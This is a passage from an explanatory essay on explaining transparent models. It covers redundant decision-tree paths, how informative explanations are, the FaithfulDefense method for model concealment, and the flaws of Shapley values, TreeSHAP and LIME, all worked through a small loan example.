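Izza and colleagues list 24 published trees from textbooks, surveys and other papers, and all of them also have redundant paths. Several have the same shape as the loan tree, with two tests and one redundant path out of three. Programs that search for small, accurate trees can produce redundant paths too. In four published trees from two such programs, between 55% and 75% of paths were redundant. In one of these trees, which classifies tic-tac-toe boards, a path tests five squares although two of them, the top-right and bottom-right corners, are enough to determine the prediction.

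The largest reductions come from very deep trees. On a thyroid dataset, one path of length 40 shrank to explanations with five or six features. The path probably tests some features more than once, and any reader could merge those tests, so the reduction probably overstates how many features were irrelevant.

### Is a redundant path a bad explanation?

A redundant path is still true, because everyone who meets its conditions gets the prediction. Izza and colleagues state this before defining redundancy. They conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. Someone who values truth and can tolerate length could therefore accept every number above and keep using paths as explanations.

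I think that reply is right as far as the guarantee goes.

The full path even has an advantage, because it records every test the tree ran, including the one the shortened version leaves out. An applicant whose file wrongly showed a default could spot the mistake from the full path.

People tend to read a list of conditions as a list of reasons. In one example from Izza and colleagues, unnecessary conditions distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter. Another example uses a published decision tree that predicts whether someone will reoffend. For a 20-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes, the tree predicts "yes". The path includes the absence of juvenile crimes, though age and prior offences are enough for the prediction. Every condition on the path is true, but a defendant could easily conclude that their clean juvenile record had counted against them.

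Shortening a rule also makes it apply to more people, so the shorter explanation reveals more about the model. The applicant's full branch gives the outcome for the ten people with high debt and no default, while "debt at least 40%, so refuse" gives it for all fifty people with high debt.

### Explanations that narrow nothing down

Suppose the lender explains the refusal by saying that the model refused the application. This is true and specific to the applicant, but useless. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) use this case to argue that faithfulness isn't enough. They ask how far an explanation narrows down the models that could have made the decision.

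Let F be the set of models that the applicant considers possible beforehand, such as all trees up to a certain depth. Let f be the lender's actual model and x₀ the applicant. Günther and colleagues define two smaller sets:

- F_predict contains the models in F that give x₀ the same prediction as f.
- F_explain contains the models in F_predict for which the lender's explanation would also be correct.

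An explanation is non-trivial if F_explain is smaller than F_predict, so that it rules out at least one model. It is informative if F_explain is also less complex:

Rₙ(F_explain) < Rₙ(F_predict)

Here Rₙ is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a set of models can fit random labels. To calculate it, draw n cases at random and toss a fair coin for each to label it +1 or −1. Then find the model in the set whose outputs agree best with the labels, and average the agreement over many repetitions:

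Rₙ(F) = E [ sup over g in F of (σ₁g(x₁) + … + σₙg(xₙ)) / n ]

The σs are the coin tosses, E is the average over cases and tosses, and "sup" is the highest value that any model in F can reach. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set that can fit any labels scores 1, while a set with only one model scores 0 because a fixed model agrees with coin tosses only by chance.

The loan tree is small enough to work this out by hand. Suppose the applicant knows that the lender uses only D and H, but not how, so F contains all 16 ways of assigning "refuse" (+1) or "approve" (−1) to the four combinations. With n = 1, if the applicant already knows the outcome for the randomly drawn case, all the remaining models give the same answer, and their average agreement with the coin toss is 0. Otherwise some model always matches the toss, and the agreement is 1. R₁ is therefore the share of applicants whose outcome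 is still unknown.

| What the applicant knows | Applicants with a known outcome | R₁ |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction only | 10 | 0.9 |
| "No default, debt at least 40%, so refuse" | 10 | 0.9 |
| "Debt at least 40%, so refuse" | 50 | 0.5 |
| "With debt below 40% you would have got the loan" | 50 | 0.5 |
| The whole tree | 100 | 0 |

Given this background, the full branch is trivial because it only repeats that someone with the applicant's combination of features gets refused. The shortened rule and the counterfactual are both informative, but they let us work out the outcome for different people.

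The result depends heavily on what the applicant already knew. Someone who didn't know where the lender drew the line on debt would learn something from the full branch too. Someone who had already seen the whole tree would learn nothing from any explanation, because F would contain a single model. This is true even for the tree with a million endpoints, although a short rule would help a human reader. The measure also treats models as functions from inputs to outputs, so learning that the tree tests defaults first doesn't count as information.

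Günther and colleagues require a drop in complexity because ruling out a few models can be worthless. A gradient, for example, gives the effect of a tiny change in each feature. A tree's output is flat except at its thresholds, so its gradient is almost always zero. A zero gradient rules out only trees with a threshold exactly at the applicant's values, and the remaining trees can fit random labels as well as before. The explanation "A minute change in your debt would have made no difference" is true of the loan tree but gives almost no information about it.

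### What they prove about trees

Their results for trees cover several kinds of explanation. Shapley values measure each feature's share in a prediction. An anchor is a rule with a stated precision, which is the share of cases meeting the rule that get the same prediction. A single counterfactual need not be the nearest one.

| Explanation | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
|---|---|---|
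| Shapley values | not informative | informative |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | not informative | informative |
| Anchor with precision of 100% | informative | informative |
| Single counterfactual | not informative | informative |

The "informative" results for limited depth assume a large enough sample size n, and those for anchors with 100% precision assume that the rule covers a real share of the population.

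The negative results rest on the same idea. A tree of unlimited depth can fit any labels on a finite sample by putting each case in its own tiny leaf. These leaves can be so small that the tree still has the precision required for an anchor, or the averages required for the Shapley values, so the explanation leaves the set of possible trees as flexible as before. But a tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves. If fitting a sample uses all of them, none are left to satisfy the explanation, so some labels that were possible before become impossible.

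Rules from a transparent tree do well by this standard. A branch is an anchor with a precision of 100%, and so is an abductive explanation that states ranges. Both are informative even if the tree could be of any depth, provided they cover a non-negligible share of cases, because an exact rule fixes the model's behaviour over a whole region. A rule that holds for 99% of the people it covers isn't informative when depth is unlimited, since the tree could still make any predictions on a finite sample by treating those cases as exceptions.

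Counterfactuals differ in a similar way. Telling rejected applicants only that debt of 39% would have led to approval informs them about a single point. If they also learn that no smaller change would have worked, they know that everyone closer to them than that point would be rejected too. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with this guarantee is informative for trees of any depth. Establishing that no smaller change would have worked requires access to the tree's structure.

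Other endogenous explanations are less informative. For a generalized additive model, Shapley values recover each feature's contribution, centred on its average, but they are uninformative if the shape functions can be trees of any depth. Such functions could jump anywhere, so a list of contributions can be exact for one applicant and give no indication of how the model treats anybody else. A lender could address this by publishing the shape functions, or at least a limit on how jagged they are. Günther and colleagues recommend disclosures of this kind, including statements about how simple a model is.

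A fair objection is that an applicant may want to know only about their own application, and "39% would have been enough" is useful to them whether or not it helps them reconstruct the model. Günther and colleagues anticipate this and answer that explanation methods themselves examine the model's behaviour on other cases, and that it is hard to judge a method from one isolated explanation. That is a good reason to use their test on methods, but it doesn't show that an uninformative counterfactual is useless to the person who receives it. They also describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient, and their yes-or-no definition doesn't distinguish a rule that covers half of all applicants from one that covers a handful.

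### True rules that reveal little

Some lenders would prefer the handful. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) considers a company that must explain its refusals but wants to keep its model secret. ("Transparent" here means that outsiders can see or copy the model.) A competitor could send in made-up applications and train a copy on the answers and explanations. True rules make this easier because each one reveals the outcome for a whole group of people.

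The FaithfulDefense method works on decision sets, which are unordered lists of rules. A decision set gives a positive prediction, here a refusal, if a case satisfies at least one rule. Decision trees can be rewritten in this form. An explanation is faithful if it includes all the conditions of a rule that the applicant satisfies. It may add other conditions that the applicant meets. The longer list is still a true rule for refusal, because anyone who meets it also meets the shorter one and is therefore refused.

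FaithfulDefense chooses the extra conditions so that the explanation covers as few people in the training data as possible, within a limit on length. Suppose the lender's two rules are "default in the past year" and "debt at least 40%", and the second rule covers fifty of the hundred applicants. For the applicant whose debt is 42%, adding "no default" to the explanation excludes forty of those fifty and leaves ten. FaithfulDefense would therefore add "no default", which Izza and colleagues would remove.

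Finding the best combination from many possible conditions is NP-hard. Zhong and colleagues either solve it exactly with an integer-programming solver, which usually takes seconds, or use a greedy method that repeatedly adds the condition excluding the most remaining people. If an earlier explanation fits a new applicant, the lender reuses it and reveals nothing more.

They tested the method on three credit datasets, with up to three extra conditions per explanation and an attacker who could make 2,000 queries. To check faithfulness, they treated each explanation as a rule for refusal and counted false positives, which were test cases that met the rule but that the model did not refuse. They compared the results with those of the surrogate method LIME.

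| Dataset | People in the dataset | FaithfulDefense | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit risk | 10,459 | 0% | 19.78% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 0% | 15.71% |
| Kaggle loan approval | 480 | 0% | 3.33% |

The zeros follow from the definition, so they mainly confirm that the program works. The model's own rules also scored zero, as did those rules with random conditions added. The figures for LIME are more informative because they show that errors of this kind can occur even when the model being explained is a transparent set of rules. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LIME, though, since its conditions describe a local approximation and aren't meant to guarantee a prediction. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they had to force it into the comparison.

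On the two larger datasets, the attacker's copy usually disagreed with the original more often under FaithfulDefense than when the lender gave out its plain rules, even after 2,000 queries. The difference was less clear on the smallest dataset. In some runs, the attacker did about as well with no explanations as with FaithfulDefense's. That is a success for the lender, but it also suggests that an applicant could learn little about the model from the same explanations.

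It is less clear that these explanations are truthful about the computation. Zhong and colleagues defend the extra conditions by pointing out that the lender could first split its rule in two. "Debt at least 40%" is equivalent to "debt at least 40%, no default" together with "debt at least 40%, default", so the explanation would be a complete rule of the rewritten model. But the rewritten model matches the original only in its outputs. The extra conditions come from the applicant's data and may involve features the original model doesn't use, partly because they are meant to conceal which features it does use. Sokol and Vogt's definitions have no obvious place for an explanation that takes some conditions from the model and others from the applicant's data, even though every such explanation is a true rule.

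The concealment has a drawback for applicants. Zhong and colleagues say that FaithfulDefense isn't meant to provide recourse, meaning advice on what to change to get a different decision. Many features are hard to change, such advice would expose the model, and the laws they discuss require explanations but not recourse. But they also say their explanations help applicants check their data, appeal and improve their situation, and extra conditions make all three harder. Suppose the lender's explanation is "debt at least 40% and less than a year in the current job", and only the debt condition comes from the model. An applicant who corrects the job record to show three years will still be refused because of the debt.

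## Do Shapley values computed on a transparent model stay truthful to it?

Shapley values measure how much each feature contributes to a prediction. A scorecard already contains numbers of this kind, but a decision tree doesn't, so lenders who use trees often compute Shapley values. Lenders in the United States have a legal reason to want these numbers, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision, as Filom and colleagues note in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (2023).

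Shapley values computed on a transparent model depend partly on a rule from outside it. They look endogenous because the calculation runs the model itself, on its own features, with no second model to imitate it. But the calculation also needs predictions for cases where some features are unknown, and the loan tree can't give one for an applicant with a clean record and no debt figure. Someone has to add a rule for averaging over the missing value, and different rules produce different Shapley values.

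### The formula

Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Here the members are the features, and they divide the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output. Suppose we reveal the applicant's features one at a time and note how much the expected output changes at each step. The changes depend on the order, so the formula averages over all orders:

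φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ over all orders R of [ v(Sᴿ ∪ {i}) − v(Sᴿ) ]

Here n is the number of features, Sᴿ is the set of features revealed before feature i in order R, and v(S) is the expected output when we know only the features in S. With two features there are only two orders, so the value for default is

φ_D = ½ [v(D) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(D, H) − v(H)]

Shapley proved that only this formula meets a short list of conditions. For example, the shares must add up to the total, and a member who never adds anything must get nothing. But the proof takes v as given, and a machine-learning model doesn't come with a v. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare the two usual ways to define it:

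- The interventional rule fixes the known features and fills in the others from the whole population, ignoring any correlation between the two groups: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].
- The observational rule fills in the unknown features only from cases that share the known values: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Suppose we know only that an applicant has no default. The interventional rule samples their debt from all 100 applicants, 50 of whom have high debt, so the expected refusal rate is 50%. The observational rule samples it from the 50 applicants without a default, 10 of whom have high debt, so the expected refusal rate is 20%.

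### Credit for a feature the model doesn't use

A linear model shows the difference most clearly. Let f(x) = b + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ, and let μᵢ be the mean of feature i. Under the interventional rule, an unknown feature adds its weight times its mean. Revealing feature i replaces βᵢμᵢ with βᵢxᵢ and leaves every other term alone, whatever we already know. The change is the same in every order, so

φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

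With a weight of 0.05 per percentage point, a debt of 42% and a mean debt of 30%, the Shapley value for debt is 0.05 × 12 = 0.6. A feature with a weight of zero always gets a value of zero. The values in the centred version of the second lender's scorecard (−1.5 for default, +1 for debt and +0.8 for the job) were already interventional Shapley values. For models of this kind, the Shapley values are the model's own terms measured from a stated baseline, and the guarantee holds as well as it did for reading off the points.

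Now suppose the model uses only debt, and we also ask for a value for the number of credit cards the applicant holds. Under the observational rule, revealing the cards after the debt changes nothing. But revealing the cards first changes the expected debt, because people with many cards tend to owe more. If x₁ is debt and x₂ is the number of cards, the cards get

φ₂ = ½ β₁ (E[x₁ | x₂] − μ₁)

If applicants with this many cards have an average debt of 38%, the cards get ½ × 0.05 × 8 = 0.2, a third of the credit, even though their weight in the model is zero. Debt gets the remaining 0.4.

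Chen and colleagues found the same effect in real data. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years for 25,535 participants in an American health survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. Body mass index had interventional Shapley values of zero, but its observational values were not zero, and including it in the explanation made the other features look less important.

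They see a possible use for this when a lender removes a sensitive feature but the model reconstructs it from correlated ones. Observational values may reveal the problem, although a simple check of correlations could too. But someone may take a non-zero value as evidence that the model uses the feature, which is the mistake Rudin found in the accusation that COMPAS depends on race.

Correlation also shifts credit among features that the model does use. In a simulation, Chen and colleagues gave three features weights of 1, 2 and 3 and explained a case in which each feature was one unit above its mean. When the features are independent, the observational and interventional Shapley values are both 1, 2 and 3. When the last two features have a correlation of 0.8, the observational values become 1, 2.4 and 2.6, while the interventional values stay the same.

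### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that the right rule depends on what the explanation is for, because interventional values are true to the model and observational values are true to the data. They think a loan applicant who wants to know why a bank refused them needs interventional values, while a biologist using a model to learn about genes may need observational ones.

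They tested the lending case with a logistic regression trained on loans from LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to their means, one at a time, starting at the top. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. In a linear model, though, setting a feature to its mean lowers the log-odds by exactly its interventional value, so no other ranking could have done better. The experiment confirms what the interventional value means, but it doesn't show that real applicants would find it more useful, since few can change one feature and leave the rest alone.

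The gene experiment is a fairer comparison. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Observational values recovered more of the 40 genes because they gave some credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped. But they got similar results by applying interventional values to an elastic net, a linear model that itself spreads weight across correlated features. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while estimating the observational values took six hours.

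The gene experiment is evidence against the guarantee holding for observational values, because they did well there by crediting genes that the lasso didn't use. When a credited feature isn't among the model's inputs, as with body mass index, the explanation also fails the "same features" half of Sokol and Vogt's definition.

The usual objection to interventional values is that they rely on impossible cases. Breaking correlations between features can produce a 19-year-old with 20 years in the same job, and the model's output for that person counts towards the average. The output is still a fact about the model, but if the model behaves oddly where it had no training data, those outputs affect the explanations of ordinary applicants.

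### The loan tree under both rules

For the applicant with no default and debt at 42%, the expected refusal rates are:

| What we know | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 60% |
| No default | 50% | 20% |
| High debt | 100% | 100% |
| No default and high debt | 100% | 100% |

The interventional values are

- default: ½(0.5 − 0.6) + ½(1 − 1) = −0.05
- debt: ½(1 − 0.6) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.45

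and the observational values are

- default: ½(0.2 − 0.6) + ½(1 − 1) = −0.20
- debt: ½(1 − 0.6) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.60

Both pairs add up to 0.4, the difference between this applicant's certain refusal and the average refusal rate of 60%. Under the observational rule, the clean record counts four times as much because people with clean records also tend to have little debt. The tree would be the same if the hundred applicants did not show this correlation.

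The interventional values also depend on the population. If defaults and high debts were as common as before but independent of each other, the tree would refuse 75% of applicants, and both rules would give −0.125 for default and 0.375 for debt. The interventional rule breaks the correlation between known and unknown features, but the average refusal rate still reflects that correlation. The statement "Your clean record contributed −0.05" is therefore incomplete unless the lender also states the comparison group and the rule.

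With those details added, the statement is true of the tree's outputs, but it doesn't describe how the tree computed them. Under either rule, each of the forty applicants with both a default and high debt gets 0.2 for default and 0.2 for debt, although the tree stopped at the default test and never used their debt.

### When the order of the tests changes the numbers

TreeSHAP is a fast algorithm for computing Shapley values on trees. Its original version, called path-dependent, uses neither of these rules. When the tree tests a known feature, the algorithm follows the branch that the case would take. When the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way.

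Suppose we know only that the applicant at 42% has no default. The loan tree tests default first, so the algorithm follows the "no default" branch to the debt test, where 10 of the 50 training cases had high debt. The expected refusal rate is therefore 20%, and the Shapley values are −0.20 and 0.60, the same as the observational pair.

The equivalent tree tests debt first. Because the debt is unknown, the algorithm follows both branches with a weight of one half each. The high-debt branch ends in a refusal, and the other reaches the default test, where a clean record leads to approval. The expected approval rate is therefore 50%, and the Shapley values are −0.05 and 0.45, the same as the interventional values. The two trees make the same decision for every possible applicant, but their explanations differ.

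It would be wrong to conclude that testing default first makes TreeSHAP observational. Here are the values for all four kinds of applicant, with default before debt in each pair:

| Applicant | Interventional | Observational | TreeSHAP, default tested first | TreeSHAP, debt tested first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debt only | −0.05, 0.45 | −0.20, 0.60 | −0.20, 0.60 | −0.05, 0.45 |
| Default only | 0.45, −0.05 | 0.60, −0.20 | 0.45, −0.05 | 0.60, −0.20 |
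| Both | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.20 |
| Neither | −0.30, −0.30 | −0.30, −0.30 | −0.45, −0.15 | −0.15, −0.45 |

For people with only a default, the match is reversed. For people with neither problem, TreeSHAP matches neither rule, because both rules give the clean record and the low debt equal credit for the approval, while TreeSHAP gives whichever feature the tree tests first three times as much credit as the other.

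Filom and colleagues prove the general point with a similar pair of trees, which compute the same function of two features but test them in opposite orders. TreeSHAP ranks the features differently for the two trees in at least 27% of cases. A larger training set doesn't help, because the algorithm converges to the wrong averages.

Filom and colleagues chose their numbers so that the two trees score almost equally on the measures that training algorithms use to choose a test. They did this to answer the objection that an algorithm would pick the best tree, so the other one doesn't matter. In the loan example the scores tie exactly, because either first test produces one group of fifty refusals and one group with ten refusals and forty approvals. The order of the columns in the data file could therefore decide which tree the lender gets, and so what the lender tells applicants.

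This is awkward for a definition based on provenance. Path-dependent TreeSHAP uses only information from the trained tree, namely its tests, its leaves and the number of training cases at each branch. It uses the tree's own features and is highly translucent, so by Sokol and Vogt's definition it should be a clear example of an endogenous explanation. The interventional values depend only on the tree's outputs and the population, but computing them requires data that the tree does not contain. For example, the loan tree records that fifty applicants defaulted, but not how many of them had high debt.

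TreeSHAP gives debt 0.2 for the forty applicants with both problems, although the tree never tested their debt. If TreeSHAP is meant to reflect how the tree works inside, as a defender could say, it should give debt no credit for these applicants.

One remedy is a second version of TreeSHAP, which estimates interventional values from a sample of background cases. Filom and colleagues report that it had become the default in the standard software. It gets slower as the sample grows, and the documentation recommends only 100 to 1,000 cases. For trees that apply the same test at every node on a given level, Filom and colleagues derive an exact formula for interventional values that needs only the counts stored in the model. The loan tree would qualify if the lender added a debt test to the "default" branch, since its four leaves would then record all four groups of applicants.

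They also prove that interventional values are the same for all cases in the same cell of the grid formed by a tree's thresholds. Observational values can differ within a cell. For example, if the default rate rises with debt, approved applicants with debts of 5% and 39% can get different observational values, although the tree treats them identically.

### Getting an additive model back

The result for linear models extends to generalized additive models. If a model has a separate function for each feature and no interactions, revealing feature i changes the expected score by fᵢ(xᵢ) minus the average of fᵢ, regardless of the order in which features are revealed. The interventional Shapley values are therefore the centred shape functions, even if the features are strongly correlated.

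In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) prove a general version of this result for n-Shapley values, which assign numbers to combinations of up to n features as well as to single features. If a model has interactions among at most n features, its n-Shapley values recover it as a sum of such terms. This holds for the interventional rule even when features are correlated, but the observational rule requires independent features. They also trained a GAM without interactions on census data and approximated its Shapley values with a standard program. These values lay almost exactly on the GAM's own curve.

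Ordinary Shapley values are the case n = 1, so they recover only models without interactions. For other models they split each interaction evenly among the features involved:

φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ Σ fᵢⱼ + ⅓ Σ fᵢⱼₖ + …

For the applicant at 42%, the interventional rule breaks the loan tree's output into a constant of 0.6, −0.1 for default, +0.4 for debt and +0.1 for their combination. Splitting the 0.1 equally between the two features gives −0.05 for default and 0.45 for debt. The additive form based on conditional averages, described earlier, had −0.4 for default, +0.4 for debt and +0.4 for their combination. Splitting that last term equally gives the observational values, −0.20 for default and 0.60 for debt.

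The split loses information. The purified form that used the actual applicants had the terms −0.25, +0.25 and +0.4, and it also gives Shapley values of −0.05 and 0.45. Someone who sees only the Shapley values can't tell which form produced them. Bordt and von Luxburg note more generally that one can't tell from individual Shapley values whether a model consists of separate effects or complicated interactions. A feature's Shapley value can even be zero because interactions with opposite signs cancel out.

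The theorem recovers one representation of the model as a sum, which may not be the one the lender stored. A lender could store the loan rule as D + H − DH, with terms of 0, 1 and 0 for this applicant. The 2-Shapley values would still be −0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, with a constant of 0.6. As with purified tables, these values and the constant sum exactly to the output, but they aren't the numbers the program adds. For a model without interactions, the two representations differ only by a shift of each curve up or down, which is why the method works so well there.

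### Large scores for irrelevant features

The default record of the applicant at 42% is irrelevant in the logical sense of the previous section, because high debt alone guarantees the refusal. Yet both averaging rules give it a non-zero value. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, consider such values misleading. They prove that for any number of features, four or more, there are functions for which an irrelevant feature gets the largest score.

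Their example has four features that can be on or off. The output is 1 if feature 4 is on and exactly two of the other three are on, and 0 otherwise. In the case being explained, all four are on, so the output is 0. Feature 4 is irrelevant because, as long as the other three are on, the output is 0 whether feature 4 is on or off. Turning off any one of the first three would change the output to 1.

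Suppose all 16 combinations are equally likely. The features are then independent and both averaging rules agree, so the choice between them can't be to blame for what follows. The average output depends on how many of the first three features we know to be on:

| Features 1–3 known to be on | Feature 4 unknown | Feature 4 known to be on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
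| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Feature 4 is equally likely to come first, second, third or last in a random order, so its Shapley value is the plain average of the four changes, 11/64 or about 0.17. The four values must add up to 0 − 3/16, and the other three features are interchangeable, so each of those three gets −23/192, or about −0.12. Feature 4 therefore has the largest score, although it is the only feature that makes no difference here.

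Even a tree with three tests can have the problem. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva describe a function that returns feature 2 if feature 1 is on and feature 3 if it is off. A tree for it would test feature 1 and then one of the others. For a case with features 1 and 3 on and feature 2 off, the tree never tests feature 3, but feature 3 gets a Shapley value of 1/8. For a case with all three on, feature 1 gets exactly zero, although the tree tests it first and it belongs to one of the minimal sets of features that guarantee the output. Its value is zero because learning feature 1 raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1 if we already know only feature 2, but lowers it from 3/4 to 1/2 if we already know only feature 3, and the two changes cancel.

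Huang and Marques-Silva found such cases in published decision trees as well as invented functions in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023). In a tree for diagnosing meningitis, at least one irrelevant feature had a larger score, in absolute value, than a relevant one in 151 of 768 cases. The same happened in 82 of 486 cases in a textbook tree that classifies fruit as ripe or unripe. One of the meningitis cases was a patient over five years old from a rural area, with no vomiting and no petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin). The patient's age, combined with either the area or the absence of vomiting, was enough to determine the prediction. The absence of petechiae was irrelevant, yet its score was −0.14, compared with 0.04 each for area and vomiting. In five decision diagrams built from public datasets, between 11.5% and 33.3% of cases were affected.

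The shares for the two trees, like the earlier figures for redundant paths, are fractions of all possible combinations of feature values, not of real cases. But the trees are ordinary, and a sixth to a fifth of all combinations is too many to dismiss.

### Average effect and logical need

The natural reply is that Shapley values measure something else. In the four-feature example, learning that feature 4 is on doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. Its score is positive because it makes an output of 1 more likely, and the other three scores are negative because together those features bring the output down to 0. So feature 4 is the main influence *against* the actual output. It looks like the main reason for the 0 only to someone who ranks features by the size of their scores and ignores the signs, as people often do.

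The same reply applies to the loan tree. The clean record gets −0.05 because it makes refusal less likely on average, so it would be odd to read that value as a reason for the refusal.

Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate this reply and reject it. They find it hard to imagine any meaning for the scores that wouldn't mislead people when an irrelevant feature ranks first and a decisive one gets zero. They also quote the claim, from an early and influential paper on the method, that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero.

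That promise is ambiguous. Shapley's condition gives zero to a feature that never changes the expected output, whichever other features' values are known. Feature 4 doesn't qualify, because it matters for other combinations of the first three features. Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature irrelevant if it makes no difference given the actual values in this case. Their examples are consistent with Shapley's theorem, but they refute the promise as most readers would understand it. The scores are accurate averages, but someone who takes them for the reasons behind a decision can be badly wrong.

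The practical harm is clearest when someone acts on the scores. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that an irrelevant feature is never part of a smallest set of changes that alters a prediction. In their four-feature example, changing the top-ranked feature would leave the prediction at 0. In Chen and colleagues' lending test, changing the top-ranked feature would always change the log-odds, because the model is linear and each feature's effect on the log-odds doesn't depend on the other features.

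Shapley values can also mislead on an additive model once a threshold turns its score into a decision. The second lender refuses anyone with 3 points or more. An applicant with a default, little debt and a new job has 4 points, and the default alone is enough for refusal. The job's interventional value of +0.8 accurately describes its effect on the score, but the job is irrelevant to the refusal. A lender who reports Shapley values should therefore say whether they explain the score or the decision.

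### Corrected scores

Critics of Shapley values have also tried to repair them, mostly by keeping Shapley's formula and changing the value function v. One problem they address is that the usual v averages class labels as if they were quantities. Suppose a model has two on-off features and returns class 3 whenever feature 1 is on. When feature 1 is off, it returns class 4 if feature 2 is on and class 0 if not. For a case with both features on, the usual formula gives feature 1 a score of zero and feature 2 a score of 0.5, although feature 1 alone fixes the class. Numbering the same classes differently can change these scores.

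*From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) describes a fix that replaces the model's output with a similarity function, which is 1 if a case gets the same prediction as the case being explained and 0 otherwise. In the example above, feature 1 now gets 0.5 and feature 2 gets zero. The scores no longer depend on the numbers assigned to the classes, but irrelevant features can still get large scores. If a model has only the outputs 0 and 1, the similarity function is either the model's output or 1 minus that output, so every score stays the same or changes sign. Feature 4 in the earlier example would get −11/64, still the largest score in absolute value.

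*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore sets a stricter condition, that a feature's score must be zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. One choice of v that meets this condition gives a set of features the value 1 if fixing them guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. Revealing a feature can then raise the value from 0 to 1 but never lower it, so a feature's positive and negative contributions can't cancel out. A feature gets zero only if it never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, which is the same as being irrelevant. In the four-feature example, the first three features get 1/3 each and feature 4 gets 0. In the loan tree, the applicant at 42% gets 0 for default and 1 for debt.

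*Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) uses definitions of sufficiency that also cover numerical outputs, because they require the output to stay similar instead of identical. These definitions depend on a chosen tolerance. If it is too large, different outputs count as the same (*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, 2024).

The stricter scores have their own drawbacks. They contain no information about the direction or degree of a feature's effect. An applicant with both problems and an applicant with neither would each get 0.5 for default and 0.5 for debt, although the tree refuses one and approves the other. A rare exception would hardly change an average, but the stricter scores treat it like a common one. If high debt led to refusal for all but one combination of features in a million, it would no longer be sufficient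 by itself and would have to share the credit with the features that rule out the exception. If only one of the applicant's features ruled it out, that feature would get half the credit.

Computation is another obstacle. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper mainly about explaining database query answers, notes that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard for some very simple classes of models. Unless P = NP, no score that is zero exactly for irrelevant features can therefore be quick to compute in general. For single decision trees, however, Huang and Marques-Silva note that relevance can be decided efficiently. A lender with a tree could therefore keep the interventional values, check each feature for relevance, and mark those that made no difference to the applicant's decision.

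## What goes wrong when a second model does the explaining?

Computing Shapley values means running the model itself. A surrogate is further removed from the model, because people read the surrogate instead. A global surrogate imitates the model over all its inputs, as the one-test tree in the first section did for the loan tree. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) treats global surrogates as a separate family of explanations. A local surrogate imitates the model only near one case, so a lender would fit a new one for every applicant. The hope is that even if a model is too complicated for a simple surrogate to imitate as a whole, a simple surrogate can imitate it near any one applicant.

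### How LIME builds a surrogate

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is the best-known local method. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. To explain a model f's output for a case x, it goes through five steps:

1. Make many altered copies of x by changing its features at random.
2. Run f on each copy and record the output.
3. Give each copy z a weight that falls with its distance D from x, such as πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). The width σ sets how far the neighbourhood reaches.
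4. Fit a simple model g to the recorded outputs, usually a linear model with few features. Copies with larger weights count for more.
5. Read g's coefficients as the effects of the features.

The fitting step solves

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

G is the set of simple models allowed, and z′ is the copy z translated into terms that people understand. L is the sum of the surrogate's squared errors, weighted by closeness. Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of non-zero coefficients.

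LIME uses only f's outputs, so it works on any model. It is also fast. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a laptop to explain a prediction made by a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds, using 5,000 altered copies of the input.

An explanation from a second model can still expose a large fault without being exactly right. In one test of LIME, a classifier trained to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME gave high weights to words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. A version trained on cleaned data scored lower on the held-out posts (88.6%) but did better on a separate set of websites, at 69.0% against 57.3%. Crowd workers who saw explanations of both classifiers were good at picking the one trained on cleaned data.

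### Every decision right, and the reasons wrong

For the loan tree, start with a global surrogate. Code a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, and fit a linear model to the hundred applicants by ordinary least squares, which weights everybody equally. The result is

score = 0.1 + 0.5D + 0.5H

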